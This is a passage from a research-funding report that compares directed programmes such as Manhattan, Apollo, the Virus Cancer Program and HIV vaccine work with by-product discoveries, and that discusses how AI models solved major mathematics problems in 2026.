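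A move of that size isn't large. Myers gives the example of a researcher who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and might go on to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, work on a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, or develop a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses. Those three projects cover a range of about two standard deviations, and all are virology. Persuading a virologist to work on something quite different would presumably cost far more, and money might not be enough.

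Myers also found that the commissioned grants were more productive, which weakens this as an argument against targeted funding. In the abstract of the early version, Myers concluded that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits. The published version went a little further, saying that the extra costs of targeted research "may be more than offset" because the scientists who pursue these grants are more productive. If so, part of the advantage comes from who applies, and it might shrink if the NIH issued many more requests and had to attract less productive scientists too.

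The estimates also come from scientists who had already published enough for a computer to compare their work with a request. Replacing their laboratory equipment alone can cost more than $100,000, and they have spent years becoming experts in one subject. A graduate student who hasn't chosen a subject has much less to give up. In a young field such as AI alignment, funding training may therefore be a cheaper way to get people working on a particular problem than persuading established researchers to switch, although Myers didn't measure this.

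## How often do large directed programmes solve the problem they were given?

Grants for one problem often help with others, but a funder who names a problem mostly wants that problem solved. Nobody seems to have listed every large programme that began with a stated goal and counted how many reached it. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that few people have studied whether sudden surges of research money are worthwhile, and that each surge is probably unusual enough to need its own case study. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collected 101 national missions to cut greenhouse gas emissions and still called the evidence for such policies "largely anecdotal".

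Famous programmes are useful for comparison, but counting them wouldn't give a base rate. People remember successes like Apollo much better than failures like the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which the US government closed in 1986.

### The nearest things to a success rate

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, tried to measure how often military users took up the results of programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon agency for high-risk technology. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programmes completed between 2010 and 2014, but DARPA had defined and recorded uptake too inconsistently for GAO to calculate a reliable rate. In the ten programmes GAO examined more closely, the most important factors were demand for the technology and a link to a subject in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when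 a programme started, which suggests that officials can partly predict which programmes will succeed, though ten is a small sample.

Other parts of the Pentagon do report success rates. GAO found that programmes for moving technology from laboratories to military users reported an average success rate of over 70%, but most chose technologies that were already fairly mature. According to GAO, the Defense Innovation Unit, which pays companies to adapt commercial technology for the military, reported that 51% of its completed prototypes went into production. That figure excludes prototypes that companies never completed, and adapting an existing product is much easier than curing a disease.

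Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's book on large projects gives a much higher failure rate. *Revisiting the 99.5 Percent Large Project Failure Rate* (Goulding and Sulibhavi, 2026) reports that 99.5% of the nearly 16,000 projects in the book's data missed at least one of their budget, schedule or promised benefits. Most of these projects weren't research. The Manhattan Project would also fail this test, because the atomic bomb cost about 15 times the $148 million that officials first estimated.

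*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) comes closest to the right kind of sample. It covers six American programmes: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, solar cells, synthetic fuels and the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Linda Cohen told the journalist Michaud that only the satellites had been worth the money (*LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*). She thought solar cells had succeeded technically but hadn't led to much of an industry. She called the other four failures because officials didn't change course when they learned that a project probably wouldn't work.

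The government planned a demonstration breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee because it expected demand for electricity to grow fast and uranium to run short. By 1975 neither looked likely, but officials kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years, and cut research on breeder technology as the reactor's costs rose. Cohen thought the project survived because it brought contracts to congressional districts across the country.

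That is one success in six, or two if a technical success is enough. Six programmes are too few to establish a rate. The count would also be different today, because since 1991 solar power has become an enormous industry and one of the cheapest sources of new electricity.

### Seven programmes compared

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives the costs of the two most famous successes in 2008 dollars. The other costs in the table are approximate and not adjusted for inflation.

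| Programme | Goal and deadline | Cost | Known at the start | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb, before Germany had one | $22 billion | Uranium atoms can split and release energy, but nobody had produced a chain reaction | Successful test in July 1945 |
| Apollo, 1961–72 | A man on the Moon and safely back by the end of the 1960s | $98 billion | The physics of spaceflight; one man had orbited the Earth | Landing in July 1969 |
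| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | The sequence of human DNA by 2005 | About $3 billion | How to read DNA, but much too slowly | Nearly complete sequence in 2003; last gaps filled in 2022 |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021 | At least $18 billion | The virus's genetic sequence, and earlier vaccine work on related viruses | Two vaccines in use by December 2020, but only about 64 million doses by the end of January |
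| War on Cancer, from 1971 | A cure, which some campaigners hoped for by 1976 | Over $100 billion | Treatments for a few cancers, but not what causes most of them | US death rate down by about a third since 1991; no general cure |
| Fusion power, from the 1950s | Electricity; a 1980 US law aimed for a demonstration plant by 2000 | Tens of billions of dollars | Fusion powers stars and hydrogen bombs | No power plant |
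| HIV vaccine, from 1984 | A vaccine; in 1997 President Clinton set a ten-year goal | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | The virus, but not how a body could become immune to it | No approved vaccine |

The Manhattan Project is an odd model for research funding because most of its money went to construction. Wellerstein writes in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) that around 80% went to the factories that made uranium and plutonium, and 4% to Los Alamos, the main scientific laboratory.

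Bush's wartime research office had already done much of the work on whether an atomic bomb was possible. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, report that its contracts for this work came to $19 million, less than 1% of the bomb's eventual cost. In 1942 there were five plausible ways to make the explosive material and nobody knew which would work on a large scale, so the scientists in charge proposed pilot plants for all five. That December a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, in a reactor that would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. By the spring of 1943 the programme had dropped one method, and it dropped another soon after. Arrow recommended this strategy for research in general, although here every team had the same target.

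The Human Genome Project also started without the technology it needed. Critics pointed out that nobody could scale up the existing method of reading DNA, so its managers first paid for faster and cheaper methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* compares it with Europe's Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate an entire human brain. Critics said at the start that the technology for this wasn't close to existing. The project ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, with useful neuroscience but no simulated brain.

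Critics said similar things about the genome project and the brain simulation project, so early scepticism alone is a poor guide to whether a project will succeed. The outcomes may have differed because the genome project needed a better version of methods that already worked, whereas nobody knew enough about the brain to say what a correct simulation would contain.

Operation Warp Speed paid companies to manufacture vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, which produced one of the first two vaccines, took an advance order from the programme but not its development money. Gross and Sampat think the programme achieved its aims, but that the government might have done better with a broader effort, since the pandemic had raised dozens of other problems that needed research.

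Progress against cancer has been real but slow. In 1971 President Nixon called for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" (Kantor and Whalley, *Moonshot*, 2023). The US death rate from cancer went on rising for another 20 years. It has fallen since then because fewer people smoke, doctors find some cancers earlier and treatments have improved, so the fall is not all due to research. Cancer still kills about 600,000 Americans a year.

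Fusion is a less clear failure of directed research, because Congress never provided money on the scale the 1980 law planned. In December 2022 American scientists fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a small target containing fusion fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the laser light delivered to the target, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Their laboratory's main purpose is nuclear weapons research, so even this milestone came partly from work aimed at something else.

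HIV vaccine researchers have had a clear target and decades of steady funding. Their best result, in a 2009 trial in Thailand, was a vaccine that cut infections by about 31%, and later trials didn't reproduce it. Meanwhile, drug companies have developed other ways to prevent infection. In 2025 American regulators approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that protected nearly everyone who received it in trials. Whether directed research on HIV counts as a success therefore depends on whether the problem is defined as making a vaccine or preventing infection.

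### The Virus Cancer Program

In the early 1960s, researchers had good reason to suspect that viruses caused many human cancers. They had known since 1911 that a virus could give chickens tumours, and had since found viruses that caused leukaemia in mice. The polio vaccine had just shown how much a campaign against a virus could achieve.

In 1964 the National Cancer Institute set up a programme to find the viruses behind human leukaemia, hoping to develop a vaccine, and later widened it to all cancers. According to MIT News, the institute spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars over 15 years, more than the Human Genome Project later received. The book review *Robin W. Scheffler, A Contagious Cause* explains that the search was central to the War on Cancer, whose founding law provided about $100 million in new funding.

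Managers ran the search much like a missile project, planning the steps from finding a virus to testing a vaccine. They used contracts to pay companies and universities for large supplies of viruses, cells and laboratory animals. But unlike missile engineers, they didn't know whether their target existed. The historian Robin Scheffler, quoted by the Cancer History Project, compared the programme to building a rocket "for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". In 1974 an outside committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder criticised the small circle of scientists who controlled the contracts, and concluded that too little was known to justify such a narrowly targeted effort. The programme wound down in the late 1970s without finding a virus that caused most human cancers, because no such virus exists.

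The programme did help researchers find out what causes cancer. In 1969, two scientists at the National Cancer Institute, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, proposed that animals inherit virus genes that can turn a cell cancerous, which they called oncogenes. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) connects this idea to the facilities the institute had built to develop a cancer vaccine.

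The theory was wrong about where the genes came from. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that the cancer gene in the chicken virus was a copy of a normal chicken gene that the virus had picked up. Cancer could therefore begin with damage to an animal's own genes, without a virus. Some modern cancer drugs depend on this discovery. Imatinib, for instance, blocks an enzyme made from a gene that researchers first found in a mouse leukaemia virus.

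The programme also helped with AIDS, a disease nobody had heard of when the programme began. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently discovered the enzyme that some viruses use to copy their genes into a cell's DNA. Baltimore used a mouse virus that the programme supplied. Robert Gallo's laboratory at the institute then learnt to grow human T cells, a type of immune cell, and by 1980 had found a virus that uses this enzyme and causes a rare human leukaemia. HIV belongs to the same family and infects T cells. The Cancer Research Institute's *When AIDS Was a Cancer* credits Gallo's cancer research with enabling both his team and Luc Montagnier's in France to find HIV. That discovery led to a blood test and a way to screen donors.

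The programme provided what this report calls ingredients for the discovery of HIV. Gallo and Montagnier found the virus while looking for the cause of AIDS, so their research was directed, and it used tools from the earlier directed programme. The programme failed to find a cancer vaccine. Viruses cause roughly a tenth of human cancers, and vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus now prevent many of those cases, but these vaccines came largely from other research.

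Many molecular biologists later thought the programme had been wrongly called a waste, and its results support them. It is harder to say whether researchers would have learned as much, or learned it sooner, from $6.5 billion in ordinary grants. The programme is also weak evidence for undirected research, because the money was for a vaccine throughout.

### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

In his 1970s book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon couldn't fix the problems of its poor city neighbourhoods. Much of that contrast remains. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) observed that people have learnt to prevent or cure many deadly diseases but have made little progress in how they educate children.

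In 2008 he and Sarewitz proposed three conditions under which research is likely to solve a social problem quickly. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine works in nearly anyone who gets it, even in a badly run health system, while a method of teaching reading depends on the teacher, the school and the child.
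2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccination had one for two centuries, and it came from trial and error and folk wisdom before anyone understood immunity.

Sarewitz said that when a problem doesn't meet these conditions, funders shouldn't promise success in the short or medium term. He said they should describe the research as creating fundamental knowledge and having a significant chance of failure. That description would have been accurate for the Virus Cancer Program in 1964.

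The rules fit most of the cases in the table. The bomb, the Moon landing and the genome all had obvious tests of success, and the genome project had a method to improve. But HIV is a problem for the third rule. Vaccines are Sarewitz and Nelson's own example of a technical core, and a trial can show fairly clearly whether a vaccine prevents infection, so someone applying the rules in 1984 might have expected success. Sarewitz and Nelson could reply that the core has to work on the problem in question, and that no earlier vaccine worked on anything like HIV. That reply is reasonable, but it means a funder needs to know a good deal about the problem before using the rule.

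It was partly predictable that an HIV vaccine would be harder to develop than a Covid-19 vaccine. Most people recover from Covid-19, so the immune system can defeat the virus, but almost nobody clears HIV without treatment. A funder could ask whether anything in nature already does what a programme is trying to do, although this wouldn't have helped predict whether the atomic bomb project would succeed.

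Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue in *Technology policy and global warming* that a programme's success also depends on who will use the result. The US government was practically the only customer for both the bomb and the Moon rocket, so once they worked, the job was done. A low-carbon technology succeeds only if power companies, farmers and drivers around the world adopt it in place of equipment that already works, and early versions are usually expensive and unreliable. Mowery and colleagues therefore thought that a climate programme modelled on Apollo would waste money. They wanted a price on carbon, wide sharing of publicly funded inventions, and subsidies for early buyers.

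American energy research partly supports them. Between 1974 and 2008 the government spent $118 billion on it in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo cost, but achieved much less. The Congressional Research Service noted that the programme had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as low prices and a clean environment. Its funding was also spread over 35 years and never exceeded 0.1% of national income, compared with 0.4% for Apollo at its peak, so unclear goals may not fully explain the poor results. Solar power became cheap after governments such as Germany's subsidised panel installation, which gave manufacturers a reason to keep improving the panels.

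### What else the money bought

Supporters of large programmes often claim that the side effects justify the cost. Economists have tested this claim for the two best-known American programmes, with different results.

In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) studied more than 2,200 research contracts that Bush's office signed during the Second World War, worth over $9 billion in today's money. They divided American patents by county and technology and compared the combinations that had received a lot of wartime money with those that had received none. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded combinations were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones.

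Companies and inventors had gathered in places where the government had paid for research, and the growth there didn't depend on continued federal funding. Some of that growth could have moved there from elsewhere in the country. But Gross and Sampat also found that by 1970, American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting. Inventors moving within the United States wouldn't explain that difference.

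The race to the Moon had weaker effects. These are hard to measure because NASA hired companies that were already good at this kind of work and might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out which technologies the race would require, then searched older American patents for places that already specialised in them. They could then identify local industries that were likely to receive NASA money for reasons unrelated to their later growth. In the 2023 draft, each dollar paid to contractors raised local manufacturing output by about $1.60, much the same as other government spending. They found no sign that NASA's technology made neighbouring firms more productive, although they couldn't measure benefits outside manufacturing or from NASA's own laboratories.

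*Moonshot*, the published version (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), describes the economic effects as "only modest". Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the geopolitical benefits were real. Apollo was therefore a good way to reach the Moon but a fairly ordinary way to stimulate manufacturing. The wartime contracts had wider effects, perhaps because they covered radar, electronics, medicine and dozens of other subjects. The difference may also reflect the measures used, which were patents for the wartime contracts and factory output for Apollo.

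A rapid increase in funding can do damage too. Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003 and then left it almost flat. Laboratories had hired many young researchers, who then had to compete for money that was no longer growing. The success rate for grant applications fell from 30% to 12%, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and many of those researchers never found permanent research posts.

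### Were the problems nearly solved already?

The successes may well show good timing more than the power of directed research, because governments tend to launch these programmes only when a problem is close to solvable. Bush gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets because it had "a better chance of being developed during this war". By 1941 British physicists had calculated that a bomb small enough for an aircraft was feasible. The Federation of American Scientists even recommends starting a moonshot only when people can already see roughly how to reach the goal.

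Bush's office backed two ways of making penicillin. One was to grow more of it from mould, which people could already do on a small scale. Output rose from 40 million units a month in 1942, enough for about 40 patients, to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for about 650,000. The other was to make it chemically, which meant first working out the molecule's structure. Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture worked on this, and some scientists promised results within months. They didn't succeed during the war, but what they learnt helped others make new kinds of penicillin in the 1950s.

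The malaria programme had a similar result. After Japan cut off the supply of quinine, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The search produced chloroquine, which transformed malaria treatment after the war but arrived too late for the soldiers. The soldiers instead took atabrine, an older German drug, once researchers had shown that it was safe and effective.

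But governments also start programmes too early. Nobody knew enough to make a cancer vaccine in 1964, an HIV vaccine in 1984 or a simulated brain in 2013, and all three programmes missed their goals. The Human Genome Project succeeded despite starting before the technology was ready, but it needed a faster method rather than a new understanding of DNA. On these cases, Polanyi seems closer to the truth than Sarewitz. Money and a clear test helped people solve hard engineering problems, but didn't reliably produce major advances in understanding by a deadline. Sarewitz could fairly object that neither fusion nor HIV vaccines had a customer as rich and determined as the wartime Pentagon.

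Even so, a problem that is ready to be solved still takes deliberate effort. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists, but its government never paid for an industrial programme like the American one. Germany had neither a bomb nor a working reactor when the war ended.

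## Where did the solutions to famous hard problems come from?

Most hard problems take decades of work by many people with different funders and aims. Tracing a problem back from its solution shows what each person was trying to do. In two cases from medicine and one from mathematics, deliberate work on the problem came late, after by-products of other research and borrowed methods. These cases are well known partly because their histories make good stories, so lists of problems written before any of them were solved offer a fairer test.

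### The polio virus and the spare cultures

In 1935 two American teams tested polio vaccines on thousands of children. They made the vaccines from the spinal cords of infected monkeys, because nobody knew how to grow the virus outside a living animal. The vaccines gave no clear protection, and several children became paralysed or died. The next year Albert Sabin and Peter Olitsky grew the virus in the laboratory, but only in nerve tissue, which is dangerous to inject because it can make the immune system attack the brain.

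In Boston in 1948, John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins found a way to grow polio virus without nerve tissue. Weller had prepared cultures of human skin and muscle tissue to grow the chickenpox virus, and had a few left over. The laboratory had polio virus in its freezer, so he added some to the spare cultures, and it grew. Researchers could now produce the virus in quantity and test for it in a tube instead of a monkey. The three men shared a Nobel Prize in 1954.

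Weller had made the cultures for another virus, so the method was a by-product by the definition used here. But he put the polio virus into them on purpose, and the group had apparently thought about trying polio before. Some of their money also came from the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity that existed to defeat polio. The step therefore looks directed if we judge it by the charity's goal rather than by what the cultures were made for.

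The work that followed the tissue cultures was clearly directed, and it moved fast where earlier directed work had stalled. The foundation had already paid several laboratories to sort strains of the virus, which confirmed that a vaccine had to cover three types. Jonas Salk killed the virus with formaldehyde, and his vaccine succeeded in a 1954 trial involving about 1.8 million children. The United States had about 58,000 cases of polio in 1952 and fewer than 1,000 in 1962.

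A count of key articles, like the one Comroe and Dripps made for polio, can't show that directed polio research was held up until a single paper about some spare cultures was published.

### Weight-loss drugs that began as diabetes research

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, mimics GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. Few of the people whose research led to it were trying to treat obesity.

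| Period | Step | What the researchers wanted | Role in treating obesity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | The gene for the hormone glucagon turns out to contain the code for GLP-1 too | To learn how the body makes glucagon, which raises blood sugar | Ingredient |
| 1987 | Teams in Boston and Copenhagen show that a short form of GLP-1 releases insulin | To understand the control of blood sugar | Ingredient |
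| 1992 | John Eng finds a similar but longer-lasting molecule in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard | New hormones | Ingredient |
| 1996 | A London team shows that GLP-1 in the brain makes rats eat less | To understand appetite | Ingredient, or directed if appetite research counts as obesity research |
| 1990s and 2000s | Chemists at Novo Nordisk make versions of GLP-1 that last in the blood | A diabetes drug | By-product |
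| 2010s | Novo Nordisk tests the drugs in people with obesity | A weight-loss drug | Directed |

Natural GLP-1 lasts about two minutes in the blood. Chemists at Novo Nordisk attached a fatty acid to it, which makes it bind to a common blood protein, and a later version, semaglutide, needed only one injection a week. In a trial published in 2021, adults with obesity or excess weight lost about 15% of their body weight over 68 weeks on semaglutide, compared with 2% on a placebo.

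Companies had meanwhile searched directly for weight-loss drugs, with poor results. American regulators had fenfluramine withdrawn in 1997 because it damaged heart valves, and European regulators suspended rimonabant in 2008 because of its psychiatric effects. This is a fairly good example of a by-product succeeding where directed research had struggled. It is a weaker example of help from unrelated research, because diabetes and obesity often occur together and many scientists study both. Someone who wanted to treat obesity in 1990 could sensibly have funded work on hormones the gut releases after meals.

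### The Kadison–Singer problem

In 1959 the mathematicians Richard Kadison and Isadore Singer posed a question from quantum mechanics. Very roughly, they asked whether complete information about one set of compatible measurements always determines a unique state for the whole system. Over the next few decades other mathematicians showed that the question was equivalent to open problems in several fields, including signal processing. In 2004 Nik Weaver found a version that was only about splitting a collection of vectors into two balanced groups.

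The computer scientist Daniel Spielman was working with Joshua Batson and Nikhil Srivastava on a different problem, which was how to simplify a network by removing most of its links without changing its overall behaviour. A network that directly connects every pair of 1,000 computers has 499,500 links. Their method could replace it with a network of about 100,000 links, whose strengths are adjusted to keep the total capacity between any two halves of the network correct to within a factor of about 1.5.

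In 2008 the mathematician Gil Kalai pointed out to Spielman that this resembled the Kadison–Singer problem. Choosing links that preserve a network is a lot like choosing vectors that preserve a balance, except that Weaver's version does not allow the vectors' strengths to be adjusted. Spielman and Srivastava, joined by Adam Marcus, then worked on the problem for about five years and solved it in 2013.

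Their theorem concerns a collection of vectors whose squared components add up to 1 in every direction, where no vector has a squared length above ε. They proved that any such collection can be split into two groups so that each group's total in every direction is at most (1 + √(2ε))²/2. If ε is 0.01, this limit is about 0.65, or 65% of the total. As ε shrinks, the limit approaches 1/2, which is an even split.

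The work on networks supplied an ingredient, but the solution itself came from directed research. Still, operator theorists, who had worked on the problem for decades, would have had little reason to fund a computer scientist who simplified networks. Kalai's remark also affects how we classify the case. If Spielman's first method had happened to settle Weaver's version, the solution would have been a by-product. The method fell slightly short, and because he knew what he was close to, he spent five years deliberately working on the problem. This probably happens often with famous problems, since researchers whose work comes near one tend to notice and start working on it. If we classify solutions by their final step, we will therefore count few by-products, even if the crucial idea came from elsewhere.

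### Lists written in advance

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three have now been solved, all by people who were trying to solve them.

Grigori Perelman solved the first, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003. It concerns how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. He set out to prove a more general conjecture about three-dimensional shapes, using a technique that Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982 and developed for that purpose. The other two solutions came in 2026 and involved AI. OpenAI answered the Navier–Stokes question, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, in September. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

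Three cases are too few to establish a rate. Even if 60% of such solutions were by-products, three chosen at random would all be directed about 6% of the time. A million-dollar prize also encourages people to work on a problem deliberately, so the list may favour directed solutions.

The mathematician Stephen Smale published a longer list of 18 problems in 1998. The Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebra, is number 16, as Aragon notes in *One Tiny Map*. Smale also included the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes question and the search for a faster kind of algorithm for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. In 2026 AI produced major results on all four. The linear programming result came in November, alongside one on matrix multiplication. David Hilbert's list of 1900 is less useful for counting, because several of its 23 problems are too vague to have a clear solution.

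The largest list comes from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives the totals as 565 solved and 652 open. Nobody has recorded what the solvers of those 565 were working on, so we can't tell from the list how many solutions were by-products. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran the AI model Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom had marked as open. The team solved four and found that nine more already had solutions in older papers. Some of the people who wrote those papers may have answered Erdős without knowing it. Others knew, including Erdős himself, who in 1977 settled a problem that hobbyists later thought they had solved with AI. In both cases, the solutions were missing from the list until somebody searched for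 an answer to that specific problem.

Bloom's problems also vary widely in difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that many had received little attention and proved easy once someone made a modest effort, so it asked Bloom to choose the ones he thought were both significant and difficult. He picked 68, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. Future solutions to these will be better evidence of where solutions to hard problems come from.

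The research group AI Impacts collected data on notable conjectures and found that they had a half-life of roughly a century, so about half were still open 100 years after they were posed. At that rate, the expected number of Millennium problems solved by the summer of 2026 was about 1.2 out of seven, and the actual number was one. The chance of solving at least one of the remaining six in any given three months would have been about 1%, but two were then solved within three months of each other.

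### How people chose the problems that AI solved in 2026

| Result | How the AI came to work on it | What the solution drew on |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved, May | OpenAI tested a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems | Algebraic number theory |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved in three or more dimensions, July | One mathematician suggested it to another, who gave it to Claude Fable 5 | A construction that mathematicians later explained through multiplying simple polynomials |
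| Stronger bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, August | An Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself | Published work from 2000 onwards |
| Navier–Stokes question answered, September | OpenAI set a new model on all six open Millennium problems | The model's own solution to a simpler problem |
| Riemann hypothesis proved, November | Alpöge had hoped to work on it since he was a student | A proof of a related result from the 1960s |

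Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points, among n points on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's best arrangement used a number system called the Gaussian integers, which the model replaced with more complicated systems that have more symmetries. Algebraic number theorists knew those systems well but hadn't connected them to this question. OpenAI (2026) reports that it didn't train the model specifically for mathematics or target it at this problem.

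The Jacobian conjecture is that any polynomial map that can be reversed near every point can be reversed everywhere. Akhil Mathew suggested the problem to Alpöge, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Claude found a counterexample in three dimensions, a map that can be reversed near every point but sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Terence Tao, who explained the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), thought brute force was highly unlikely to find it, because a map of that size would normally have to satisfy about 1,300 equations, far more than it has coefficients to adjust. The two-dimensional case is still open.

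The August result is the only by-product in the table. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros satisfy it. Claude tried 650 ideas for proving the whole hypothesis, and none worked. On a second attempt, about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half and raised the figure to 67.2%, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. A transcript in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* shows a smaller example, in which one copy found that its assigned idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object for a purpose its instructions hadn't suggested. In Yaqub's terms the August result is Walpolian, though the problem Claude solved was closely related to the one it was given.

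The Navier–Stokes question is whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI began work on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was wrong, but it came from real work on a related question by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company also gave its agents some easier problems, and how nearly 100 of them solved a version of the question for fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and showed them that solution. A group of about 10,000 agents answered the original question 88 hours after the start. Executives told reporters that the work had cost millions of dollars,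 according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

So even within a directed effort, managers started with several targets and moved resources when one looked promising, much as Arrow recommended. Agents also worked on the other five problems but solved none of them.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. André Weil had proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler method for part of it. Alpöge planned to extend Stepanov's method to ordinary whole numbers. He supplied that plan and some of the early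 ideas, and Claude did much of the rest. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who was also working on the hypothesis deliberately, had separately written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still reading.

### What the failures cost

Announcements like these leave out most of the attempts. After OpenAI published ten results in August, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* complained that the company gave a cost of around $2,000 but not the cost of the unsuccessful attempts.

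For two larger batches, the number of problems attempted is known. In May, another DeepMind team solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. Williams counts 706 results in the same release. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

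Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. That is cheap for a problem that professional mathematicians had left open, although it excludes the cost of building the model.

These batches can't supply a by-product rate, because OpenAI and DeepMind started from lists of questions and reported the answers.

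### Is a general tool aimed at a problem a by-product?

An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's researchers had built the model to be good at reasoning in general, and somebody then gave it the conjecture. Whether the disproof counts as directed research depends on whether the decisive step was building the model or giving it the conjecture.

On one view, the solutions are by-products of general AI research, and probably the most impressive ones on record. Training the model was surely harder than posing the problem to it. Companies spent enormous sums on general ability, while posing the problem may have taken an afternoon. Jarred Sumner, the Anthropic employee behind the August result, isn't a mathematician, and he mostly contributed by sending Claude encouraging messages such as "keep going". A geometry funder who had paid nobody to work on unit distances would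 have got the answer anyway.

On the other hand, the model had no ready answer to the conjecture until somebody asked. It also failed on most of the questions people gave it, so general ability alone wasn't enough. Mathematics isn't really unrelated to the companies' work either, since they use hard mathematical problems to measure progress and want their models to solve them.

By the definitions used here, the model is an ingredient and the solution is directed, because the work that solved the named problem began with somebody posing it. Ingredients are usually cheap for the person who uses them, because someone paid for them long ago for other reasons. Here the ingredient was new, cost far more than everything else and produced most of the reasoning. The label "directed" is accurate, but a funder would be wrong to conclude from it that the problem had needed its own research programme.

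Directed effort also varied a lot. It was close to nothing for the unit distance conjecture, several million dollars for Navier–Stokes, and weeks of an expert's full attention for the Riemann hypothesis. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on fluid equations for most of a year, starting from an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent several years developing.

All of these problems also had a precise statement and an answer that others could check, and both took work to establish. Erdős often posed problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version of each one before a model could try it. Proof-checking software let people trust a proof that was too long for anyone to read. AI alignment has no agreed precise statement of the problem and no agreed way to check a solution.

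### AlphaFold, a specialised tool made from general parts

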